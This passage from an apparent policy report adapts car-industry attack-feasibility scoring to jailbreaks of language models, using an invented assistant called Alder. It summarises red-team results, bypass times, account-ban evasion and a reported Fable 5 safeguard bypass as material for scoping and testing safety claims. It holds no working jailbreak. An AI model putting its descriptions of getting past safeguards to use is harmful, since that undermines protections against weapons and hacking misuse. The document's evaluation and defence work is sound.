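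Outside evaluators can supply part of what the public lacks. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September system card itself, but it also gives external testers versions of a model with and without its training against harmful requests. For risk reports, its policy lets reviewers dispute the main claims in public, so a reviewer could argue that a report had excluded the wrong attacker. Reviewers can also judge whether the company has redacted too much, but they must keep confidential information secret and cannot have a financial interest in the company.

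However, a full review is mandatory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. Crossing a weapons threshold does not by itself trigger a review, although most of the named attackers appear in those thresholds.

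The evaluator METR (2026) has reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence it used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access is enough to test an argument properly, but the section is about how AI systems could affect the pace of research and contains little about which users might build a weapon.

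The EU code also expects signatories to use independent external evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Separately, about once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. That review does not cover substantive outcomes, so Anthropic could pass it even if its safety claims left out the attackers most likely to cause harm.

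## Writing an attacker scope for a language model: a worked example

Most definitions of attackers omit time, knowledge and equipment. A developer can specify these by scoring attack paths on the car industry's scale. This example uses Alder, an invented assistant that people use through a website and other companies build into their products. Alder answers questions on most subjects, including biology, and without safeguards it could help somebody make a known biological weapon. All scores, limits and test results for Alder are illustrative.

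Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that engineers describe a car component's boundary, functions, preliminary design and security assumptions before analysing it. Alder's boundary contains the model, the filters on questions and answers, and the account system. It excludes theft of the model's weights, which needs a separate claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also leaves out theft. It groups safeguards by whether they block harmful answers, restrict access, or maintain protection over time, and Alder has some of each. The model refuses harmful requests, and the filters catch some of what it misses. The developer checks users' identities, bans accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and patches them daily.

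### Adapting the five factors

The automotive factors were designed for an object that an attacker can hold, so some of them need new definitions for a language model. They come from the Common Criteria (2022) manual for evaluators, which describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for different technologies. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, makes several adjustments, including replacing the window of opportunity with the number of cards an attacker needs.

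*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is also a precedent for language models. It adapts ISO/SAE 21434 to study attacks on people who use Google's Gemini assistants, scoring six factors from 0 to 3 and averaging them. The sixth factor is how much the victim has to do for the attack to work. Alder's scope doesn't need it, because here the user is the attacker.

| Factor | Levels and points for Alder |
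|---|---|
| Hours of effort | Up to 8 hours 0; up to 40 hours 1; up to 160 hours 4; up to 1,000 hours 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise in getting past safeguards, and in the harmful field | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; expert in both 8 |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public 0; shared with business customers in confidence 3; limited to the safeguards team 7; limited to a few individuals 11 |
| Requests and accounts | No risk of a ban 0; up to 50 requests on one account 1; up to 500 requests on ten accounts 4; more 10 |
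| Equipment | Laptop and public chatbots 0; rented computing power, fine-tuning access or a specially retrained model 4; a system built for this attack 7; several such systems 9 |

The points and rating bands come from ISO/SAE 21434, and only the definitions are new. The arithmetic is therefore familiar, but 14 points may not be the right boundary between high and medium feasibility for a chatbot. A developer would have to check that boundary against real attacks.

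Hours replace calendar time because someone who tries for three hours every Sunday for six months has spent only 78 hours. The original levels are converted to hours at 40 hours a week. The total includes the time everyone involved spends finding and using a way past the safeguards, but not the rest of the work on a weapon. If a program tries variations overnight, the computer counts as equipment.

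The scope rates expertise in getting past filters and in growing microbes separately, because a person may have either skill without the other. It records both levels but counts only the higher one, as the Common Criteria manual recommends when an attack takes several kinds of expertise. The manual reserves its "multiple experts" level for fields that are strictly different. These two are different enough, so a team with experts in both scores 8.

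The knowledge factor covers what an attacker knows about the safeguards, because much of how language models work is already public. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) bases this factor on whether the attacker can see all, some or none of a system's inner workings. Alder's levels depend instead on who has received the information, which the developer can check in its own records.

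The window of opportunity needs the biggest change. Anyone can use Alder at any hour, so on the original definition every attacker would score 0. Attackers are limited instead by how many requests they can make before the developer bans the account, and by how many accounts they can get. A banned account is like a smartcard that the attacker ruins while experimenting on it. The Common Criteria manual also has a level called "none", for attacks that nobody would have enough time or access to finish. The manual doesn't allow that level for products that attackers can reach over a network, so Alder's developer can't use it even if it trusts its bans.

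Equipment includes computing power and other AI models because both can replace human work. It also includes fine-tuning access, which lets a customer further train a copy of the model on their own examples and may weaken its refusals. ENISA counts online services as equipment and suggests dividing the equipment levels by purchase price, with standard equipment costing up to €10,000 and specialised equipment up to €200,000. These thresholds would settle some arguments between raters.

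### Scoring three attack paths

An attack path succeeds if it produces full answers to most of the requests in a confidential test set. For the lone user, these requests concern known weapons. The expert team wants help with new weapons, and Alder applies stricter filters to those requests.

| Attack path | Hours | Expertise | Knowledge | Requests and accounts | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
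| Lone user with some skill | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| The same user with a published jailbreak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Expert team | 17 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 40 | Very low |

The lone user needs about 150 hours, some practice at getting past safeguards, several accounts and a laptop. They also need a guide to Alder's filters that the developer gives business customers in confidence. With a published jailbreak, the same person can finish in an afternoon on one account. Expertise then scores 0 because the attack path no longer requires their skill, even though they still have it.

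ENISA adds the score for discovering an attack to the score for reusing it, which here would give 15 points, or medium feasibility. Alder's scope lists the two scores in separate rows because people who copy a jailbreak don't have to discover it themselves.

Breier and Hou say that one path "dominates" another if it can do at least the same harm and requires no more of any factor. The copied jailbreak dominates the lone user's own method, so the developer gains little by making that method harder while the jailbreak still works. Once the developer blocks the jailbreak, the lone user's method may again be the easiest one left. The expert team's path remains relevant either way because it leads to a different harm.

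The lone user's score may also be too high. Breier and Hou treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs information they cannot get for themselves. If a user could learn as much from noticing which questions Alder refuses as from the confidential guide, knowledge would score 0 and the total would fall to 11, making the attack highly feasible. To justify the three points for knowledge, a developer has to show that the guide would tell the user more than they could learn on their own.

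The expert team's 40 points measure only the resources the attack requires. At $200 an hour, 1,000 hours of specialists' time comes to $200,000, and equipment at the top of ENISA's specialised range would roughly double that. RAND's scale allows up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state institution, so a state could easily afford the attack. The points leave out motivation, and the Common Criteria manual notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise and resources. "Very low" feasibility is therefore a reason to expect few such attacks, but it does not show that Alder would withstand one.

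### Limiting each factor instead of the total

A developer could state its attacker scope as a single number. Suppose it claims that Alder stops every attacker with up to 13 points, which corresponds to TAF 1. An expert in jailbreaks who spends a week on an attack, with public information, ten accounts and a laptop, has 11 points (1 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0), so the claim covers them. It does not cover a layman who works full-time for over six months, because that time alone is worth 19 points. Few readers would guess from "up to 13 points" that the claim covers the expert but not the layman.

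Raising the limit to 19 would include the layman, but it would also include anyone who keeps trying for ten years, because the top level for time has no maximum. The developer could not test a claim that covers such attackers.

A limit on each factor avoids both problems. The Common Criteria manual allows this too, and gives the example of attackers who are experts with access to specialised equipment. Alder's developer chooses these limits:

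- 40 hours of effort
- proficient in getting past safeguards, and proficient in biology, such as a graduate
- public information and the guide for business customers
- 500 requests, spread over ten accounts
- a laptop and public chatbots

The claim covers attackers who are within all five limits, and it is false if any attack path stays within all five. The lone user's method needs about 150 hours, which is outside the limits, so it does not contradict the claim. The published jailbreak is within all five, so the claim is false for as long as that jailbreak works.

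The problem with this approach is its sharp cutoffs. A layman who spends 41 hours is outside the scope, although they are less dangerous than many attackers inside it. FMV's *Scheme Note 22* helps by having Swedish evaluators report known weaknesses that an attacker one category above the claimed level could exploit. By the same rule, Alder's developer should disclose the lone user's method, which exceeds only the limit on hours, and by one level.

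### The finished scope

A vague version of the scope might read: "Alder has robust safeguards against misuse by malicious actors. Experts have tested it extensively, and we consider the remaining risk low." This wording does not identify the malicious actors, and no test could prove it wrong. The finished version fits on a page.

| Entry | Attacker scope for Alder, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Study, office work and general questions, including biology up to university level. Not laboratory work with dangerous organisms. |
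| Foreseeable misuse covered | Students who paste in a jailbreak on a dare. Users who follow advice on laboratory safety without checking it. |
| Attackers covered | Anyone seeking help with known biological weapons who stays within all five limits: 40 hours; proficient in getting past safeguards and in biology; public information and the business guide; 500 requests on ten accounts; a laptop and public chatbots. |
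| Access routes | The website, and products of business customers who verify each user's identity. The developer offers no fine-tuning and gives Alder no tools. |
| Exclusions and reasons | Users who exceed a limit: one method works after about 150 hours, and the developer has not yet found a fix. Expert teams and states: they can afford to defeat the safeguards. Thieves, and staff or contractors with unfiltered access: a separate security claim covers them. |
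| Who carries the excluded risk | Persistent users: the developer, whose reviewers investigate repeated warnings on an account. Thieves and staff: the security team. Expert teams and states: the public, since no one else has agreed to carry this risk. |
| Evidence | In October 2026, 30 outside testers had 60 hours each and the full allowance of everything else. None succeeded, but a success rate of up to about 10% among similar attackers would still be consistent with this result. |
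| Events that void the claim | A published jailbreak works. The developer changes the model, filters or ban rules, or adds tools or fine-tuning. A business customer stops verifying users. Internal details of the filters leak. Six months pass without new tests. |

The scope covers the student's dare because the developer follows Guide 51 here rather than ISO 21448. The laboratory advice needs separate accuracy tests, which the developer still has to add to the evidence entry.

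Critics may object that 40 hours is too low a limit for a product that could help with biological weapons, because anyone serious about making one might well spend longer trying to get past the safeguards. If a regulator demanded a limit of 160 hours, the developer would have to block the lone user's method or admit that it cannot meet the demand.

The entry on excluded risk may be the most uncomfortable to write. A car maker can share a risk through insurance or a contract, but the people a biological weapon would hurt have not agreed to take on any of the risk. If the developer left the entry out, they would face the same risk without being told.

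Some developers will object that a scope like this helps attackers by telling them that 150 hours may be enough. The objection has some merit for known weaknesses. A developer could publish the limits and give the details of the 150-hour method only to reviewers. The AI Security Institute likewise accepts that developers need not share every sensitive detail with everyone involved. But if the public version did not mention the method at all, readers would not know that the developer had already seen the safeguards fail just above the limit.

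A test finished in October may be out of date before the scope appears in December. Under CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2020), another version of the Swedish guidance, evaluators should search public databases again for new vulnerabilities if 30 days have passed between their assessment and the final report. Alder's developer could search for newly published jailbreaks on the same schedule.

### When another company builds on the model

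Suppose a company that sells study software to schools builds a biology tutor on Alder. Like a car maker that buys a chip developed out of context, the company inherits the assumptions behind the supplier's safety claim, and it can violate them without changing the model.

To make the tutor easy to use, the company lets pupils ask questions without logging in and sends everything to Alder through one company account. Alder's developer can no longer ban a single pupil, and banning the company would cut off every school. The lone user's score for requests and accounts falls from 4 to 0, which lowers the total from 14 to 10 and raises the feasibility from medium to high. The scope's limit of 500 requests no longer holds, because an attacker can send as many as they like.

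The company then lets the tutor search scientific journals and run calculations. The 30 testers attacked a model without these tools, so their results do not apply to the tutor. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, an AI policy institute's comments on draft US guidance, notes that access to external tools affects what a model can do. It recommends assessing a model's capabilities both in absolute terms and in combination with such additions. CDT (2024), a US digital rights group, warned in its comments on the draft that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to products built on its model. It wanted developers to tell the companies that build on their models how uncertain it is that these assessments and guardrails will apply.

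The developer can make this easier by writing each assumption as something the other company can check. For example, a software team can implement "verify the identity of each user, and pass a separate user number with every request", but not "deploy responsibly". The contract should also require the company to report any assumption it stops meeting, because the developer may not be able to tell from the requests it receives.

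The tutoring company can rely on Alder's scope again if it brings back individual accounts and removes the tools. If it keeps the tools, it has to write its own scope and pay for its own tests.

### Drafting errors and how to spot them

Breier and Hou end their method with a list of criteria for reviewers, each aimed at a recurring mistake in analyzing car hardware. Several of those mistakes are just as easy to make with a language model. The table adapts the criteria for those mistakes and adds others based on the Alder example.

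| Error | How a reviewer can spot it |
|---|---|
| The scope names attackers without limits, as in "low-skilled actors". | Describe one person, such as a biology graduate with a free weekend, and ask two colleagues separately whether the claim covers them. If they disagree, the limits are missing. |
| The evidence only describes the safeguards. | Cross out every sentence about what the safeguards are, and see whether any test results remain. |
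| The testers were weaker than the attackers covered. | Compare the testers' hours, skills, information, accounts and equipment with the limits, one by one. |
| The score reflects the inventor of an attack but not the people who copy it. | Score the path again for somebody who has written instructions. |
| The same obstacle counts twice. | Ask which fact each point rests on. |
| The scope gives a total without its scale. | Recalculate one path under both ISO/SAE 21434 and EVITA. If the totals differ, the scope has to name its scale. |
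| An exclusion is permanent. | Look for the event that would reopen it. |

Breier and Hou do not accept the presence or description of a countermeasure as evidence that it works. They cite a chip with a parity check, which can detect a change to a single bit. The check was ineffective against laser attacks because a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. Similarly, the sentence "a classifier reads every answer" is not evidence that the classifier works, because it may read every answer and still miss most of what it should catch.

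Double counting is harder to see. Clymer and colleagues convert each account ban into the extra hours an attacker needs because of it. If Alder's developer used those hours and also gave points for the number of accounts, one ban would raise the score twice. The developer can count either the hours or the accounts, but should state in the scope which one it used.

The reviewer should also look for attackers nobody has mentioned. Breier and Hou point out that engineers easily overlook a car's owner, because it seems odd to protect people from their own vehicle. The equivalent for Alder is a paying customer who has passed the identity check and uses only one account. The reviewer can list everyone who can message Alder or change its settings, including staff, contractors and the pupils who use the tutor, then cross out each group the scope covers or excludes. If any group is left, the developer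 has not yet decided whether its claim applies to them.

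## Testing the stated scope and revising it when attacks become cheaper

The evidence entry in Alder's scope is based on a test in which 30 outside testers had 60 hours each. The test supports the claim because the testers had more time than the attackers the claim covers, and as much of everything else as the scope allows. But even a good result becomes weaker evidence over time, because attackers learn from each other.

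### Matching testers to attackers

When a tester fails to get past a filter, that is evidence that people no more capable than the tester would fail too. If experts with 60 hours cannot get past it, graduates with 40 hours and the same information probably cannot either. But if an expert gets through in seven hours, a claim that covers only graduates may still be true, and the developer has to test graduates to find out.

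Alder's testers need both kinds of skill in its scope, at least as a team. An experienced jailbreaker working alone might get a fluent answer without noticing that it is useless in a laboratory.

The testers' access also has to match that of the attackers the claim covers. If the developer exempts testers' accounts from bans, the test is a hard one for the filters but does not test the bans. If testers attack an earlier version of the model, the result applies to that version.

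The number of testers limits how strong the conclusion can be. If n testers all fail, the highest success rate p that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 testers, p is about 10 per cent, the figure in Alder's scope. Lowering p to 1 per cent takes about 300 testers. The formula assumes that the testers resemble real attackers and work independently, so 30 people who swap ideas in a chat group count as fewer than 30 testers.

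Even a 1 per cent success rate is worrying for a universal jailbreak, because if one attacker in 100 finds it, the other 99 can copy it. Testing before release can show that a jailbreak is hard to find, but the developer still has to watch for someone finding one after release.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

In early 2025, Anthropic published its first large test of this kind, on "constitutional classifiers", which are filters trained on written rules about what to block. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put a more usable version online for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions.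 Four got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

Participants averaged about 16 hours each in the first test and 11 in the second, well below Alder's limit of 40, so a total of thousands of hours doesn't show that a test covered very persistent attackers. Some people surely worked much longer, and a developer that wants to make a claim about persistence should report how long those people worked as well as the total.

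By 2026 Anthropic was testing safeguards against hacking in much the same way. Its weapons thresholds set no time limit for an attacker, but its June system card for Claude Fable 5 comes close to setting one for hacking. The company expected its classifiers to hold "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This specifies the attackers' time and skill, but not their accounts, equipment or knowledge of the safeguards.

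The tasks in these tests included developing ransomware and compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that somewhat older models could usually complete without safeguards. Otherwise, a tester might have failed because the model was not good enough at hacking, and the safeguards would have looked more effective than they were.

By 5 June, a public competition had received about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8, an older model with safeguards similar to Fable's. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports that these attempts took an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, each for a specific and fairly simple task, but no universal one. The average attempt took about 36 seconds, so most were probably quick tries or automated. A separate private competition used Fable itself and, according to SC Media, produced no jailbreaks from 2,000 submissions.

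The September system card for Fable 5.1 describes a more concentrated effort, in which Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. The company found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that each consisted of requests its policy allows. In four of those sessions, the testers still ended up with a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied what was missing.

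Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. That is a reasonable argument about harm, but a safety claim should still specify whether a success with outside help counts against it, because real attackers can also use two models and Alder's limits explicitly allow public chatbots.

Two other outside teams used different measures. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 that could serve attack or defence. The attacker obtained useful information for only two queries, both in the second group. These results support the same conclusion as the 74 hours, but there is no obvious way to convert a number of prompts into the time a person would need.

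In OpenAI's own hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of defence, including classifiers. But a refusal rate cannot support a claim about attackers until somebody measures how quickly repeated attempts succeed.

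### How long bypasses take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the closest thing to a direct measurement of attacker effort. Its red team times how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found one in every system it had tested, and the resulting answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

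In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies gives rounded times for other comparisons and calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". The table combines these figures with AISI's interim results for Fable 5, which Anthropic published in its June system card.

| What the experts attacked | Time needed | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
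| A leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Recent models from two developers | About 30 minutes and 5 hours | Universal jailbreaks |
| Fable 5, single questions about hacking | A few hours | Answers in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities |
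| Fable 5, hacking tasks with many steps | About two more days | Some harmful steps, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

The last two rows aren't comparable with the others because AISI had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of task. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

The first two rows show a fortyfold improvement, from ten minutes to seven hours, that the car industry's time score doesn't reflect. Alder's scale gives 0 points for any time up to eight hours. The rows' points differ only because the first bypass was already available to copy, while the second took an expert. A developer should therefore keep the measured time as well as the score.

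The middle rows show why a claim should name the kinds of requests tested. Companies defend best against biological requests. If a developer tests only those and then claims that its model "resists jailbreaks for five hours", it may overstate the time by a factor of 30 for other requests, such as the man's request for a letter to frighten his former partner.

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also notes that a model's compliance does not show that its answer is correct or that a novice could use it. For both reasons, seven expert hours may understate the obstacles a novice faces. Neither point applies to someone who knows the field and copies a finished jailbreak.

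Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool may sharply reduce the expert hours an attack takes, even if the safeguards stay the same. Because it replaces skill with computing power, testers should record human hours and computing costs separately.

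### How car makers keep an analysis current

Clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers this problem for vehicles, and its activities continue until the manufacturer ends cybersecurity support. Engineers collect information about possible threats and sort it using triggers, which are criteria for deciding whether information is relevant to a component. They then analyse any weaknesses they find and manage those that are vulnerabilities, meaning that somebody can exploit them as part of an attack path.

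Suppose a manufacturer's trigger is any report about the Bluetooth chip in its key fobs. A researcher gives a talk about a flaw in that chip, and the manufacturer's engineers find that their fob has it. They work out whether a thief could use the flaw to open a car, rate how easy that would be, and decide whether to fix it.

UN Regulation No 155, whose requirements began to apply in 2022, makes such work a legal duty in countries that apply it. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* that manufacturers must keep their risk assessments current and be able to respond to new vulnerabilities and incidents. The regulation also requires them to report their monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management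 system. No AI developer in the earlier comparison of definitions faces a similar duty tied to its list of attackers.

Drawing on their own projects and on discussions with practitioners at seven or more automotive companies, Grimm and colleagues criticise ISO/SAE 21434 for giving little guidance on how to do what the regulation requires. The standard has a side note that engineers can update threat scenarios when they evaluate new information, but it does not specify when to update the rest of the TARA.

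They propose that engineers update the feasibility rating and the risk when a new weakness belongs to a known attack path. If it belongs to no known path, the engineers missed a threat in their original analysis. They treat incidents similarly, except that an incident may change the impact rating or reveal a kind of damage nobody had considered.

Grimm and colleagues also criticize the standard for letting engineers start handling an incident only from within the process for handling a vulnerability. They point out that a company may see the incident first, and that containing it can be more urgent than finding the cause. Likewise, a language model developer that notices hundreds of accounts getting dangerous answers should be able to restrict access before anyone knows which jailbreak they used.

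SOTIF also covers monitoring in clause 13, on the operation phase, which ISO added in 2022. The clause describes what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve issues. For a chatbot, this would include complaints from people like the father who got the wrong dose. Teams should share findings between the two kinds of monitoring, since a confused user can stumble on a weakness that an attacker could later exploit.

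### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Many Hyundai and Kia cars sold in the United States had no electronic immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless it recognises the key. In 2015, immobilisers were standard on 26 per cent of the two brands' models and 96 per cent of other makers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body. Thieves worked out how to start the cars without a key. After videos of the method spread on TikTok and other sites, teenagers with no training began stealing cars.

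The institute found that theft claims for Hyundai and Kia vehicles rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023. In February 2023 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. The companies offered free software for about 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias.

The table scores the theft before and after the videos, using the standard's points. The levels are estimates.

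| Factor | Thief who works out the method | Thief who has seen a video |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **1** |
| **Feasibility** | **High** | **High** |

The total falls by ten points, but the rating stays the same because everything up to 13 points counts as high. A manufacturer that reopened its analysis only when the rating changed, instead of tracking the total, would have missed the largest change in the history of these cars. An analysis done before the videos should already have rated the theft as easy, so the missing immobilisers were a known kind of risk that became much more common.

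The videos may also have increased the impact of the thefts. A professional thief wants to drive away unnoticed and sell the car, while a fifteen-year-old who steals one on a dare may crash it. If the engineers had rated the theft as a major financial loss, the deaths would be a reason to raise the impact to severe. In the standard's example matrix, that raises the risk value from 4 to 5 with no change in feasibility. Engineers would catch this by following the rule that Grimm and colleagues propose for incidents, but not by reviewing attack feasibility alone.

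The software prevents the car from starting without the key once the owner has locked it with the fob. In 2024 the institute reported that cars with the update had 53 per cent fewer theft claims than comparable cars without it. Locking the car any other way is an easily foreseeable misuse, and the software then gives no protection. The companies' defence against thieves therefore depended partly on owners locking their cars with the fob, and on millions of them arranging to have the software installed.

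### The Jeep hack

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a *Wired* journalist was driving it on a motorway. They turned on the wipers, turned up the radio and cut the transmission. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days, and the network operator blocked the connection the researchers had used.

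This attack took two experts months of work. On the car industry's scale, an attack that takes a team of experts up to six months scores at least 25 points, so its feasibility was rated very low. That rating was correct for the first attack, but anyone who received the finished software could have repeated it with far less effort, from anywhere with a connection to the network.

Miller and Valasek had told the company about their findings months earlier, and they left an essential part of the attack out of their publication. An imitator would have had to recreate that part, so copying the attack still scored well above copying the Kia thefts, even though both were public. AI developers can get a similar benefit when testers report jailbreaks privately and publish only how long each one took.

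A single attack can affect many cars at once. One video made millions of cars easier to steal, and one flaw exposed every vulnerable Jeep on the network. These cases are counterexamples to the objection that car standards cannot help with language models because only AI attacks spread to every copy at once. A developer that hosts its own model has one advantage over the car makers because it can update the safeguards for all its users at the same time, but it loses this advantage once it releases the weights.

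### Reopening the claim for Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company had to re-examine a claim almost immediately after releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

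Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Although it considered the bypass minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day.

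The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, so it shows that the developer fixed the reported problem but gives little information about the next one. The definition of a bypass also changed. By September, Anthropic allowed everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had often blocked. Comparing bypass times between the two versions would require the same list of forbidden requests for both.

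The government and the company disagreed about how serious the report was, and they had no agreed scale to settle it. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a hacking jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) by adding up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
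- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below it. A public technique gets the full score for the last item, so publication alone can raise the total, as it should have done for the Kia thefts. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

The first item gives a jailbreak a 0, and scoring stops, if existing tools can already do the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. This rule makes sense for triage but could be too generous for a safety claim, since several developers with equally weak safeguards could each point to the others and rate their own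 jailbreaks as harmless. A claim that Alder stops certain attackers is false if they get through, even if other chatbots would have helped them.

### Triggers for reopening a claim

Alder's scope already lists events that void it, but most of them lack numbers. One is "a published jailbreak works," and people could disagree about what "works" means. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes such a dispute, in which a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and the company denied that it was real. The developer can avoid this by choosing the test in advance.

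It also helps to distinguish a lapsed claim from one under review. The developer and its customers must stop relying on a lapsed claim, but they can keep relying on one under review until a fixed date. The thresholds below are examples for Alder.

| What the developer measures | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak, tried on the confidential test set within 24 hours | It gets full answers to most requests within all five limits | Claim lapses until a fix passes new tests |
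| Time that outside testers need, measured every three months | 40 hours or less, within the other limits | Claim lapses |
| The same | Over 40 hours, but less than half the previous time | Review within 30 days |
| Cost of a successful automated attack | Less than a proficient attacker's 40 hours of work would cost | Review, with a new score for equipment |
| Old jailbreaks, tried again on each new version | Any of them succeeds in more than 1% of attempts | New version is not covered |
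| Requests an account can make before a ban | More than 50 in a typical test | Review of the limit on requests |
| Traffic that passes through the filters | Less than 100% on any route in the scope | Claim lapses for that route |
| Tools, fine-tuning or new ways to reach the model | Any addition | Addition is not covered until testers have tried it |

OpenAI already does something like the fifth row when it tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. These tests are necessary because a more capable model does not automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the model's defences.

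The row on bans is there because Alder's request limit depends on how quickly accounts are banned. The scope allows 500 requests on ten accounts, or 50 each. If the ban system slows down and an account lasts for 200 requests, an attacker with ten accounts can make 2,000. The claim may still be true as written, but it no longer covers attackers who make more than 500 requests, even if they have no more accounts than before.

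A developer could avoid most of these triggers by not checking for them, because a drop in bypass time below 40 hours goes unnoticed if nobody measures it. Alder's scope therefore also expires after six months without new tests, and the people who run the tests should not be the ones who want to keep the product on sale. Triggers can also be too sensitive. Every false alarm takes up testers' time, and a developer that suspends its claim for each boast on social media will soon start ignoring such boasts.

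When a claim lapses, the developer has to tell the companies that rely on it. The company behind the biology tutor for schools may have copied Alder's scope into its contracts, and pupils can use a jailbreak on the day it is published. The developer should agree with that company in advance how quickly it will send the warning, and whether the company has to switch off biology questions until the fix passes its tests.

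## How courts and regulators treat misuse that a maker excludes

Suppose somebody spends 200 hours getting past Alder's safeguards and uses the answers to hurt a stranger. The developer's safety claim is still true, because it covers only attackers who spend up to 40 hours. But the stranger never agreed to that limit and can still sue the developer. Courts and regulators decide what the developer should have done, and the exclusion limits only what the developer claims to have shown.

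### What the law expects a maker to foresee

US product-liability law varies by state, but makers are commonly responsible for uses they could have foreseen as well as those they intended. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a case against Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

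Neither test depends on whether the maker approved of the use. Florida courts also accept that almost any product can injure someone who misuses it, so a maker does not have to choose the safest possible design.

ISO 26262's test for what is "reasonably foreseeable" depends instead on a credible or measurable rate, so engineers with data can apply it before launch. A jury applies the legal test after an injury and does not need a rate. One earlier accident may be enough to show that the maker could have expected another. A high rate is not enough for liability, because the jury must also find a defect. An ordinary kitchen knife is not defective just because people cut themselves with kitchen knives every day.

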